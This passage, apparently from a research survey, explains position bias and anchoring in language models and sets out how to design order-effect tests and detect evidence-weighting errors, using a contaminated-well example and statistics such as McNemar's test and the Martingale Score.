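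Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain why models can differ in whether they favour early or late text. Causal masking moves influence towards the start as layers accumulate, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. They estimated the strength of the residual connections in each layer, and their predictions closely matched the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset.

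Models with the same basic design can differ in whether they perform better with relevant evidence early or late. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B questions in five languages and placed the one relevant passage first, in the middle or last among irrelevant ones. In Hindi, moving it from first to last lowered Llama's accuracy from 72.9% to 64.4% but raised Qwen's from 61.9% to 64.3%. Llama did better with the passage first in every language, while Qwen did slightly better with it last in every language except Vietnamese.

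The direction of position bias can change within one model. Veseli and colleagues found that the advantage of early text faded once the input filled more than about half of the context window, while the advantage of late text remained. They also asked the models to retrieve a fact and, separately, to reason from it. When the models retrieved the fact successfully, their reasoning accuracy depended much less on its position. Much of the position bias in long texts may therefore come from models missing an item rather than giving it the wrong weight.

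Models without attention can also show position effects. *State-space models* process text by updating a fixed-size internal state one token at a time. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models on strings of random tokens. One marker token appeared several times in each string, including at the end. The researchers measured how likely the model was to produce next each token that had followed an earlier marker.

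All seven models showed position effects. Mistral-7B, a transformer, favoured later occurrences, while Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, favoured earlier ones, but no pattern separated the two kinds of architecture overall. These results are compatible with the broader claim that left-to-right processing encourages position effects, but not with an explanation that depends on attention.

In some tests, position has almost no effect. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled lists of 2 to 12 instructions and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models followed each one. Most of the search agents described earlier also showed no detectable order effect once all the evidence was in the prompt. Architecture seems to make some positions more influential by default, but a trained model can overcome this, at least on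 short inputs.

### What models learn in training

To test the effect of training directly, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 words. The architecture stayed the same while the task changed:

- When the models had to repeat the whole list in any order, they tended to begin with the first words.
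- When they had to repeat only the last one to seven words, they did best on the words nearest the end.
- When they trained on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models remembered the beginning and end of the list better than the middle.

After training on both tasks, the Llama model still recalled nearly every word, but it now began recalling from either the beginning or the end. The second task explains the recency effect, because it required the last words more often. The primacy effect is harder to explain, because the first task required every word equally. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other designs on the first task. A recurrent network, which also processes text from left to right, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every input token draw on every other, showed none. The comparison suggests that the primacy effect requires both the task and left-to-right processing,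 although the designs also differ in other ways.

They also examined *attention sinks*, which are initial tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the primacy effect but hardly affected recall of the last few words. However, in the first task the disruption reduced accuracy across the whole list, so a developer couldn't simply remove attention sinks to get an unbiased model.

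These are memory tasks, and starting with the first word does no harm if the model remembers every word. The results show that training can produce position effects in either direction in the same architecture, but not that it makes models misjudge evidence. The proposed causes are less certain for large models trained on ordinary text. Veseli and colleagues, for example, suggest that the U-shape may be more prominent in shorter inputs because models see more short texts in training.

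Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, propose a different learned habit, in which models repeat information in the order it was presented even when the solution needs another order. They conjecture that models learn this from human text. They found that models struggled with programs whose instructions run in a different order from the one on the page, and that rewriting mathematical problems to present information in the order the solution needs consistently improved performance.

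This would explain Chen and colleagues' finding that models apply logical rules in the order listed and invent facts when the next rule doesn't yet apply. The researchers named architecture, training objectives and training data as possible causes but did not test them.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how flexibly 12 models could depart from the order of presentation in problems made of nonsense terms. The scores correlated at 0.87 with the models' reasoning rankings on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. That fits their conjecture, but a better model might be more flexible for many reasons. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts in different orders.

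Similarities with human errors are even weaker evidence. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises made most models less likely to commit certain logical fallacies, as it often does in people. The models could have learned this pattern from human writing, or both could show it because they process sentences in sequence. Simple imitation doesn't explain all of the models' behavior, since many react differently from people to the timing of a question.

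### When sensitivity to order is reasonable

Writers often put the most important information first, as in a news report or a list of search results. Suppose two sources disagree about whether a well is safe. One is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, but the reader doesn't know which is which. If writers put the better source first three times out of four, the first source's claim has a 61% chance of being true. A reader who gives the first claim more weight is using the order as evidence.

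This defence has limits. If the text identifies the better source, that source's claim has a probability of 0.73 wherever it appears. If someone has shuffled the reports, the first claim has a probability of 0.5. A model that still gives it 0.61 will be right only half the time, so randomising the order reveals the error this habit causes.

Still, a model has no information about the shuffle unless it is in the prompt, so the defence fails completely only when the prompt specifies that the order is random or gives enough information about each item to make its position irrelevant. Bajaj and colleagues' strings of random tokens come close to this, because they have no writer whose priorities a model could infer. A model might still apply a pattern it learned from ordinary text, but doing so would no longer be a reasonable inference.

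A different defence is that thinking takes effort. Suppose a person's first guess is 100, the best estimate is 300, and each round of thought halves the remaining error. The estimate would move to 200, then 250, then 275. If a round is worth the effort only when it reduces the error by at least 30, the person should stop at 250, because the third round would reduce it by only 25. Stopping there leaves the answer too close to the first guess, but it is an example of *resource rationality*, which means making the best use of limited time, memory or computation.

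Some evidence suggests that limited memory contributes to order effects in people. Wu and colleagues asked 175 participants to make estimates while remembering a number. The anchor's position affected the estimates more when the remembered number had six digits than when it had two, and it affected participants with better working memory less.

The argument applies less well to a model reading a short prompt. The model does about the same amount of computation whichever item comes first, so favouring the first item saves nothing. Longer reasoning traces do take more computation, so a model that stops early may save a worthwhile amount. Wu and colleagues also argue that bias is resource-rational because averaging over every order takes so much computation, but that argument is much weaker whenever a simpler method, such as keeping a running total, would do. Saving effort also doesn't justify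 starting from an irrelevant number, such as the one on the wheel of fortune.

### How an anchor reaches the answer

Researchers can also trace an anchor's effect inside a model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* uses *circuit localisation*, which treats a model as a network of connected components and looks for a small part of it that accounts for a given behaviour. The study tests the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions, each with nine possible answers. An irrelevant sentence about a slot machine contained either a number or a row of Xs of the same length.

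The researchers measured how much the anchoring number reduced the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer that matched the anchor. They ranked the connections by estimated contribution to this reduction. To check the ranking, they kept the top connections as they were in the run without a number and replaced everything else with values from the anchored run. If a small set of connections restored most of the original preference, those connections carried much of the anchor's effect.

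Selecting connections worked much better than selecting whole components. On a scale where 1 means that even very small circuits restore the preference completely, the best method for connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, and its counterpart for components scored 0.60 to 0.71. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend on particular connections between components rather than on a few "biased" components.

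Low and high anchors took effect through similar circuits. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and a circuit found with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. Circuits carried over less reliably between the base and instruction-tuned versions. With a low anchor, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model restored 92% of the effect, but connections chosen from the instruction-tuned model restored only 29%. Training after the base stage therefore changes which connections matter most, even though the architecture is identical.

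The circuits show where the signal travels, but not why an irrelevant number affects the model's answer or what each connection computes. The study also didn't compare irrelevant numbers with useful ones, so the same routes may carry any number in the prompt. If so, blocking them would also prevent the model from using good evidence. Because the slot-machine sentence always came before the question, the results can't explain why an early anchor might have more influence than a late one.

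### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations can all be partly true, since training works on a given architecture and can teach a model to make inferences from order. But each one taken alone predicts a different response to the same change:

| Change | Architecture | Learned habit | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a similar model without causal masking | The effect disappears | The effect remains | The effect remains |
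| Train the same design on texts that put important information last | The direction stays the same | The direction reverses | The direction reverses if the prompt leaves the order unexplained |
| State in the prompt that the order is random | The effect remains | The effect remains | The effect disappears |

Salvatore and colleagues' experiments are small versions of the first two tests. Their results suggest that architecture and training both contribute, because T5 showed no primacy and changing the task produced recency in the same design. Repeating these tests on a large model would require retraining it.

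The third test needs only a prompt, but a model might fail to act on the statement for some other reason. A tester can check this by stating in another version of the prompt that the writer put the most important items last. A model that infers importance from order should then give late items more weight. If neither statement changes its answers, reasonable inference is a poor explanation for its order effect.

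## How to design a test of order, anchoring and evidence quality

If a model changes its answer when a tester reorders the evidence, the cause may be the new order, chance, a preference for the first answer on a list, or a token limit that stopped the model before it finished. A good test separates these causes. The test developed below uses the well example again, with two possible answers, "contaminated" and "safe". Its figures are invented, except those credited to a source.

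### Choosing the prompts

Each case needs a strong item of evidence for one answer and a weak item for the other. The test has to vary strength and position separately. If the laboratory result always comes first, a model that favors laboratory results will give the same answers as a model that favors whatever it reads first. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), which studies conflicts between numerical readings and written summaries, therefore varies whether the more reliable source comes first or second.

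The tester also has to swap which answer the strong item supports. That makes four prompts:

| Prompt | First item | Second item | Answer the strong item supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory finds contamination | Neighbour says the water tastes fine | Contaminated |
| 2 | Neighbour says the water tastes fine | Laboratory finds contamination | Contaminated |
| 3 | Laboratory finds nothing | Neighbour says the water tastes odd | Safe |
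| 4 | Neighbour says the water tastes odd | Laboratory finds nothing | Safe |

Suppose a cautious model says "contaminated" whenever the evidence conflicts. Its answer matches the strong item in prompts 1 and 2 and the weak item in prompts 3 and 4, so the full set shows a preference for one answer and no order effect. A tester who ran only prompts 1 and 4 would see the model's answer agree with the laboratory evidence when that came first and disagree when it came second, and would wrongly report a primacy effect.

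If the items describe events at different times, the test has to vary the order of the events separately from their order in the text. Zhang and colleagues did this in their study of source reliability. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 99.8 percentage points depending on which event was later, but by only 0.2 points depending on text order. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 52.3 points with event order and 43.7 points with text order. If every prompt had listed the events chronologically, GPT-6 Sol's sensible use of dates could have been mistaken for an extreme order effect.

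Pairs of equally strong items, such as two conflicting laboratory results, are a useful addition because choices between them are much more sensitive to position. They can't reveal a priority error, since neither answer is right. Suppose coming first adds 3 decibans to an item's weight, and the strong item in an unequal pair outweighs the weak one by 7. The strong item wins by 10 decibans when it comes first and by 4 when it comes second, so the model always chooses it. In an equal pair, whichever item comes first wins by 3. The same bias produces an order effect of 0 points in the unequal pairs and 100 points in the equal ones, so a tester should report both.

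To find pairs of equally strong items, it is safer to measure how each item changes the model's belief than to ask the model whether the two are equally strong. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B could nearly always pick the better of two unequal track records, but in their most tightly controlled cases it never identified two equal records as equal.

### Measuring each item alone

To do this, the tester runs one prompt with no evidence and one with each item by itself, each in a fresh conversation. Suppose the model gives "contaminated" a probability of 0.50 with no evidence and 0.90 after the laboratory result alone. The neighbour's remark alone raises "safe" to 0.65, which leaves "contaminated" at 0.35. If *O* stands for the odds on "contaminated", the prediction for both items together is

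$$O_{\text{both}}=\frac{O_{\text{strong}}\times O_{\text{weak}}}{O_{\text{none}}}=\frac{9\times 0.54}{1}\approx 4.85$$

which is a probability of 0.83. The division by the starting odds matters when the model leans one way before it sees any evidence, because otherwise the prediction would count that lean twice.

The prediction assumes that the items of evidence are independent given the state of the well. In a contaminated well, the laboratory result must be equally likely whether or not the neighbour has praised the water, and the same must hold in a safe well. The assumption fails if the neighbour has read the laboratory report, or if the laboratory sampled the well because of something the neighbour said. A model that accounts for such a link should give an answer other than 0.83, so the tester should write cases where the items have separate origins and say so in the prompt.

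Suppose the model gives 0.88 when the laboratory result comes first and 0.70 when it comes second. In decibans, these answers are 8.7 and 3.7, and the prediction from the single-item answers is 6.9. The order effect is the gap of 5.0 between the two answers. Their average is 6.2, only 0.7 below the prediction, so apart from the order effect the model combines the items almost as predicted.

This check compares a model only with itself, so it can't show that the model gives more weight to the weaker item. The tester needs a reason independent of the model for calling one item stronger, such as a stated error rate.

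The consistency check on biological evidence described earlier works the same way. Igoe and colleagues made each matched pair by taking a supporting result and reversing the direction of the effect while keeping its size. They left out their genetic-association data because that catalogue records only the associations that studies found, so it offers no template for a refuting result. They averaged the two orders of each pair to remove the effect of position. GPT-5.6 Sol's response to a pair differed from the sum of its single-item responses by 0.26 decibans, compared with 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.87 for Qwen3-30B-A3B with a reasoning trace.

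With longer lists, a test needs to compare middle positions as well as the first and last. Igoe and colleagues placed the same result at positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 among nine neutral results in a fixed order. One of their trained models gave it extra weight at both ends, so comparing only the two ends would not have revealed the bias. They therefore compared the first position with the average of the other three. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol had no detectable bias, and Opus 5 gave the result slightly less weight (by 0.27 decibans) when it came first.

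### Reading the results

Suppose a tester runs 100 cases in both orders, and the strong item supports "contaminated" in half of them. The model must choose one of the two answers. It follows the strong item 92 times when that item comes first and 74 times when it comes second. The order effect is 18 percentage points, and the priority-error rates are 8% and 26%.

Those totals hide which cases changed. Here is one set of results that would produce them:

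| | Follows the strong item when it comes second | Follows the weak item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the strong item when it comes first | 71 | 21 | 92 |
| Follows the weak item | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The 21 cases in the top row fit a primacy effect. The three that changed in the opposite direction may be due to chance. In five cases the model followed the weak item in both orders, and a test that counted only changed answers would miss them. These five are worth rereading first, because they may be priority errors unrelated to position, or the tester may have misjudged which item was stronger.

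Suppose reordering the evidence changes the model's answer in 24% of cases. Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester also has to run each prompt again unchanged. If the answers to the unchanged prompts differ in 10% of cases, only the remaining 14 percentage points are evidence of an order effect.

A little algebra shows what the 14 points measure. Suppose that in one case the model follows the strong item with probability *p* in one order and *q* in the other. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability *p*(1−*q*) + *q*(1−*p*). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2*p*(1−*p*) or 2*q*(1−*q*). Subtracting the average of those two from the first expression leaves

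$$(p-q)^2$$

The excess is therefore the average *squared* shift in probability, not a count of the cases that the order changed. An excess of 14 points could mean that order completely reversed 14 cases in 100, or that it moved the probability by 37 points in every case. The subtraction works only if the tester reruns both orders, because a model's answers may vary more in one order than in the other.

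The 18-point difference needs no such correction, because chance alone doesn't favour either order. But it can miss order effects that cancel out. If half the cases show primacy and half show equally strong recency, the average difference is zero while the excess disagreement is large.

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, show how much a noise baseline can matter. They tested 18 models that read text and images, usually in six orders per question, and counted a question as changed if any of the answers differed. On medical questions with retrieved evidence, reordering changed 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and 21% of Gemini 3 Flash's. When they sent the same order six times, 11% and 15% still changed. They set the temperature to 0, which many people assume makes a model's answers repeatable, but the provider's systems can still introduce randomness.

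The number of reordered runs has to match the number of identical reruns too. If a model gives its less usual answer 5% of the time, two runs disagree 9.5% of the time, but six runs contain at least one disagreement 26% of the time. A tester who compared six orders with two identical reruns would find an order effect of about 17 points in a model that has none. For the same reason, the percentages from Paruchuri and colleagues are not comparable with figures from a study that used two orders.

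### Other things that can change an answer

The tester should vary the order of the answers independently of the order of the evidence. If "contaminated" is always listed first when the evidence for it comes first, the tester can't separate the effects of the two orders. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tests each question with its options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. Each option keeps its label when it moves, and an answer counts as changed only if the model picks an option with different content. Paruchuri and colleagues also scored by content, but they reassigned the letters when the options moved, so a preference for the letter "A" and a preference for the top of the list would look the same.

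Reordering can also change the question itself. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded 52 of the 70 questions in one image dataset because the question or its answers referred to an image by its position. The problem is subtler in text, where an item that starts with "however" or mentions "the earlier test" makes sense in only one order.

Strong evidence is often longer than weak evidence, because a laboratory report has methods and figures while a rumour takes a sentence. Unless the tester matches the lengths of strong and weak items, a preference for long items will look like good judgment. Extra text can also change the order effect. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant padding more than halved it in Qwen3.5-27B. A test of a new instruction therefore needs a comparison prompt that replaces the instruction with irrelevant text of the same length.

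The wording of a prompt can greatly change the size of an effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured position bias in Gemma 4 under ten conditions with different prompt wordings. The bias was consistently toward primacy, but it was about five times as strong in one condition as in another. Testing a single wording can show that an effect exists, but a measured size such as "18 points" applies only to that wording.

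Refusals need their own category. Suppose when the strong item comes second, the model follows the strong item 74 times, follows the weak item 6 times and declines to choose 20 times. Counting every answer other than the strong one as an error gives an error rate of 26%, although the model preferred the weak evidence in only 6% of cases. Dropping the refusals gives 6 out of 80, or 7.5%, but the two orders no longer cover the same cases. Reporting all three counts avoids both problems.

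A model may also know the answer already. Using invented wells and people prevents this, and the prompt with no evidence checks for it. If the model assigns an answer a probability of 0.99 before it reads any evidence, neither item can move it far, and you can't infer much from a steady answer about how it weighs evidence.

An agent that can stop early may never read the second item. To prevent this, the tester can put both items in the prompt, as Xiao and Yu did in one condition of their search experiment, or require the agent to open everything before answering. The tester can then measure how much early stopping hurts performance by running a separate version that allows it.

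When answers are long, testers often use another language model as a judge to score them. Rewording alone can make answers look changed, and Paruchuri and colleagues' judge removed 10 to 90 percentage points of such changes, depending on the model and dataset. But the judge can also add errors, and in one check against known answers it counted 4.8 to 11.1 percentage points more changes than direct matching did. Testers can avoid needing a judge by asking for one of two fixed answers. Where that isn't possible, they shouldn't tell the judge which order produced an answer, and they should have people check a sample of its scores.

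### Two misleading results

Researchers sometimes test which parts of a reasoning trace matter by putting errors in some steps and seeing whether the answer changes. Garcia did this with written solutions to school arithmetic problems. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was 97% when it read a correct solution. Corrupting the first or middle third made almost no difference, but corrupting the last third lowered accuracy to 21%. This looks like strong evidence that the answer depends mainly on the late steps, or that the model has a large recency effect.

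However, the solutions ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", and corrupting the last third changed that sentence too. When Garcia removed the sentence and kept the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%, compared with 76 points before.

Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, on 300 problems:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
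|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The model mostly copied the stated answer. Corrupting the reasoning but keeping the correct answer line lowered the score by only 5 points, whereas changing the answer line but keeping the correct reasoning lowered it by 60. An experiment on the well could have the same problem if the laboratory report ends with "the well is therefore safe" and the neighbour only describes the taste, because the tester may be measuring the effect of where a conclusion is stated. Either both items should state a conclusion or neither should.

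Garcia first replaced the answer line with a filler sentence (a promise to verify the computation), and Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect. Control text can itself affect a model's answers, so a tester should read some of the outputs.

A token limit produced another false result, making thinking mode seem to help. *Committed Before Reasoning* asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Under five system prompts, the model wrongly recommended walking in 85–100% of sampled runs without thinking mode. With thinking mode and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the rate appeared to fall to 45–95%.

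In 35 of the runs with thinking mode, the model gave no recommendation, and in 31 of those the token limit cut off the reasoning before an answer appeared. The scoring counted these as runs without a wrong answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no run ended early, and the error rate with thinking mode was again 85–100%. Scoring unfinished runs this way could also make an order effect appear if one order led to longer reasoning than the other, so a tester should count the unfinished runs in each order before comparing the answers.

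The study's first scoring program, which searched for set phrases, disagreed with human labels on 20 of 32 new test cases. A language-model judge replaced it after agreeing with human labels on 62 of 64 cases. The judge was the same model as the one under test, which is a weakness, although a manual check of 20 real answers found no errors.

### Separating anchoring from confirmation bias

To test for anchoring as well, the tester can add a low starting value, a high one or none, and compute the anchoring index. The results are harder to interpret when the starting point is a suggested answer. A doctor who keeps a patient's suggested diagnosis despite contrary test results may have adjusted too little from it, which is anchoring. Or the doctor may have looked for evidence that agreed with the suggestion and discounted the rest, which is *confirmation bias*.

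Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that a common kind of experiment can't distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias. They discuss a 2025 study by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient influenced doctors' decisions. The researchers had not recorded what the doctors suspected before hearing the suggestion. The suggestion also named a disease, so it could have acted as a starting point or as a hypothesis to confirm.

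Martínez and Martínez propose varying the type of cue a doctor receives and whether the doctor states some possible diagnoses before or after it. The cue is either neutral, such as "you are the 47th patient today", or a suggested diagnosis. A control group gets no cue. A neutral cue can't give the doctor a diagnosis to confirm, so if it changes the judgment, anchoring is a better explanation than confirmation bias. They also recommend recording which tests the doctor orders, because ordering only tests that could support the suggestion is direct evidence of confirmation bias. With an AI agent, the record of its searches can provide the same evidence.

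The paper is an opinion article without new data, and its design needs some changes for language models. The neutral cue, the number 47, doesn't suggest any particular disease, so it works better if the model has to estimate a number, such as the probability of one diagnosis. When a model states a diagnosis before the cue, that text stays in its context and can itself become an anchor. The control without a cue should therefore have two versions, one with a stated diagnosis and one without.

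Single-item measurements offer a more exact test. Suppose a supporting item and an opposing item are each worth 5 decibans when the model sees them alone. The prompt first suggests an answer that it describes as randomly chosen, which should be worth 0. Two models could then behave like this, in decibans in favour of the suggestion:

| | After the suggestion | After the supporting item | After the opposing item |
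|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring only | +4 | +9 | +4 |
| Confirmation bias only | 0 | +7 | +4 |

Both models finish at +4, a probability of about 0.72, so their final answers can't distinguish them. The anchored model starts with the wrong belief but gives each item its usual weight. The model with confirmation bias starts correctly but counts the supporting item as 7 and the opposing one as 3. To tell them apart, the tester has to measure belief at every stage, using a separate conversation for each so that earlier answers don't enter the context.

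### How many cases

Because each case runs in both orders, the analysis should compare the two answers to each case. In the invented example, 24 cases changed their answer, 21 in one direction and 3 in the other. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0003 by *McNemar's test*. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the 18-point effect runs from 9 to 27 points, so 100 cases are enough to detect the effect but not to measure it precisely.

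A standard approximation gives the number of cases needed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level:

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,D}{d^2}$$

*D* is the share of cases whose answers differ between the orders, and *d* is the order effect. When *D* is 0.24, detecting an effect of 18 percentage points requires about 58 cases, while detecting an effect of 5 points requires about 754. A small study that finds no significant order effect may therefore have missed a modest one.

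Running each prompt several times and averaging the answers reduces noise, but it can't replace new cases. In the example, the variance of the difference between orders is about 0.21 per case with one run in each order. Unlimited reruns would only lower it to about 0.11, because the order effect varies from case to case.

Repeated measurements of one case also don't count as separate cases. *Committed Before Reasoning* took five readings of the model's internal activations before the answer in each of 22 runs. In the largest group of readings, 52 pointed to "walk" and 20 to "drive". Treating those as 72 independent results would have exaggerated the evidence, so the main test used one majority result per run. Zhang and colleagues handle this problem by resampling whole cases when they compute uncertainty ranges, as do Igoe and colleagues.

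A design with several factors also produces many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues planned 48 main tests of their prompt changes. If none of the changes had an effect, a 5% threshold would still produce 2.4 false findings on average. The researchers used *Holm's procedure*, which requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/48, the next below 0.05/47 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value that misses its threshold.

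## How to detect priority errors from outputs

The tests in the previous section need specially written prompts, but an examiner who suspects a priority error in ordinary work may have only one finished report, or a log of past answers and the documents they were based on. A single output can show that a conclusion goes against the evidence, but finding out why usually requires comparing many outputs or rerunning the system with the evidence changed.

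### Reading one finished output

Suppose an agent wrote: "The well is probably contaminated. Two neighbours independently noticed an odd taste. A laboratory test found nothing, but no test is perfect." An examiner who has the original evidence can check this in four steps:

1. List the evidence from the documents the agent received, since its report may leave something out.
2. Rate the strength of each item before reading the conclusion, and mark any items that share an origin.
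3. Find what the conclusion rests on, by asking whether the argument would still work without each item.
4. Take the strongest item against the conclusion and decide whether the report ignores it, mentions it or answers it.

The examiner rates the items before reading the conclusion because the conclusion could become an anchor, much as an earlier score affected the graders in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment. Rough categories are enough if one item clearly outweighs the rest. If two careful raters disagree about which item is stronger, the examiner shouldn't call the result a priority error.

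Here the conclusion rests on the complaints, which support it by a combined factor of 4, while the laboratory result counts against it by a factor of 10. The report mentions the laboratory result but gives no good reason to discount it. "No test is perfect" applies to every test, and the factor of 10 already allows for the contamination this one misses. Starting from even odds, the evidence favors the opposite conclusion by 2.5 to 1, so the report's conclusion is a priority error.

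A proper answer would give a reason to trust the result less, such as that the laboratory had sampled the well next door. In the earlier example, that cut the result's weight to a factor of about 2. The complaints would then outweigh it, and the agent would be right. The examiner would still have to check where the sample came from.

The correct answer also depends on the starting odds. If nine in ten wells in the district are contaminated, the probability of contamination given the original evidence is 0.78, so "probably contaminated" is correct. When the sources give figures, the Source Preference Index described earlier can also measure how closely the agent's estimate follows one source's figure.

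One report isn't enough to identify the cause of a priority error, even when the error is clear. The agent may have read the complaints first, distrusted laboratories, or given a bad answer that it would rarely repeat.

### Scoring conflicts automatically

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, automate part of this reading. A language model splits a response into single claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim has a conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. *ConflictScore-Count* is the share of claims with a conflict. *ConflictScore-Ratio* averages the following fraction over all the claims:

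$$\frac{\text{contradicting documents}}{\text{supporting documents}+\text{contradicting documents}}$$

Lower is better on both measures. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it, so a claim that acknowledges both sides can score well. If we treat the complaints as contradicting the claim that the well is safe, the fractions for the well are:

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Fraction |
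|---|---|---|---|
| The well is contaminated | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The well is safe | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The laboratory found nothing, but two neighbours noticed an odd taste | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong conclusion scores better than the right one because every document counts equally. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model the reliability of sources. An examiner can use it to find claims worth checking, but not to establish that weak evidence outweighed strong evidence.

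The score can also penalise careful writing. In a test with 100 sets of conflicting documents, about 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's reports had a conflict. Detailed instructions to hedge and name sources lowered this only to 50%, and raised Qwen3-32B's figure from 54% to 56%. Liu and colleagues suggest that scoring may split a sentence such as "A reports X, while B reports Y" into two one-sided claims, even though the report as a whole is balanced.

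They also told models about the detected conflicts and asked them to answer again, using TruthfulQA, questions that often draw false answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only encouraged it to pay attention to the evidence. But in one case, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only importing and selling chewing gum, then said that chewing it is illegal. It cited several documents that made this claim, so telling it about the conflict had not stopped it from following a misleading majority.

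A model that leaves a conflict out of its report may still have been able to identify it. When Naphade asked models directly about the GroupQA documents, they detected conflicts more than 89.8% of the time.

### Labelling a reasoning trace

If the output includes a reasoning trace, an examiner can look for the point where the model settled on a wrong answer. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing et al., 2026) used GPT-5-mini to label 750 traces that DeepSeek V3.2 wrote while solving grid puzzles. The paper defines *premature commitment* as adopting a provably incorrect arrangement and keeping it for at least three steps. GPT-5-mini could give each trace up to three labels and had to quote supporting passages.

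To test whether the labelled behaviours cause failures, the researchers gave DeepSeek V3.2 the start of a solution with one of these errors inserted and asked it to continue. They used two puzzles: Bridges, in which the player connects numbered islands, and Undead, in which the player places monsters among mirrors. The table gives the share of 455 failed traces with each label and the effect of inserting the error.

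| Behaviour | Share of failed traces | Change in accuracy on Bridges (points) | Change in accuracy on Undead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment | 32% | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| Repeating the same reasoning | 33% | None detected | None detected |
| Breaking a rule of the puzzle | 4% | −10.6 | −11.3 |

Repetition was about as common as premature commitment but did no detectable harm, while rule-breaking was rare and harmful. A monitor that ranked problems by how often their labels appeared would therefore prioritize the wrong ones. The researchers wrote the inserted errors themselves, so the drops those errors caused don't measure how much damage the model's natural mistakes did.

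The definition works for puzzles because a program can prove that an arrangement is wrong. With ordinary evidence, a judge would have to decide whether a model had settled on a hypothesis or was only exploring it. The wording of the trace may not show which, since Maniparambil and colleagues warn that a trace may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Cutting the trace short and forcing an answer, as described earlier, is a more direct check, but it requires access to the model.

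### Asking the model what mattered

When an examiner asks a model which evidence influenced its answer, the model can be wrong. Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B all the documents for each of 200 GroupQA questions and asked it to name the one whose removal would matter most. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of "yes". The model had named the most influential document on only 26% of the questions.

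The dataset has about nine documents per question, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The model's reports contain some information, but an examiner who relied on them would usually investigate the wrong document.

The model may still be better at identifying its influences than the 26% figure implies. Naphade reports that adding all the documents moved Llama's probability by less than one percentage point on average, so several documents may have had nearly equal influence. The model also had to name the document that would be "most impactful if removed", and the printed prompt didn't mention the model's own answer, so the model could reasonably have named the document most important to the question.

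A model's stated probabilities can also omit information available inside the model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open-weight models playing games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card or strategy. In four of the five comparisons, linear probes of the models' activations recovered the hidden information more accurately than the models stated it. Because the researchers trained the probes to predict the truth, the readings show what information is available in the activations, but not necessarily what the model believes.

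### Predictable changes of belief

An examiner with many outputs can look for a pattern that no single answer would reveal. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a Bayesian can't predict the direction of their own next change of belief.

Suppose someone gives contamination a probability of 0.80 before the laboratory tests the well. The test will find nothing with probability 0.09 if the well is contaminated and 0.9 if it is safe. Overall, the chance of a clean result is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.25. That result would lower the belief to 0.29, while a positive result would raise it to 0.97. Weighted by their chances, the two possible beliefs average exactly 0.80. The same holds for any evidence *E*:

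$$\sum_E P(E)\,P(H\mid E)=\sum_E P(H,E)=P(H)$$

The belief will change, but the expected change is zero. A person who expects more reading to raise their belief from 0.6 to 0.7 should already be at 0.7. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

The *Martingale Score* is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in belief from the initial belief. If $b_i$ is the initial belief on question *i*, $\Delta_i$ is the change, and a bar marks an average, the score is

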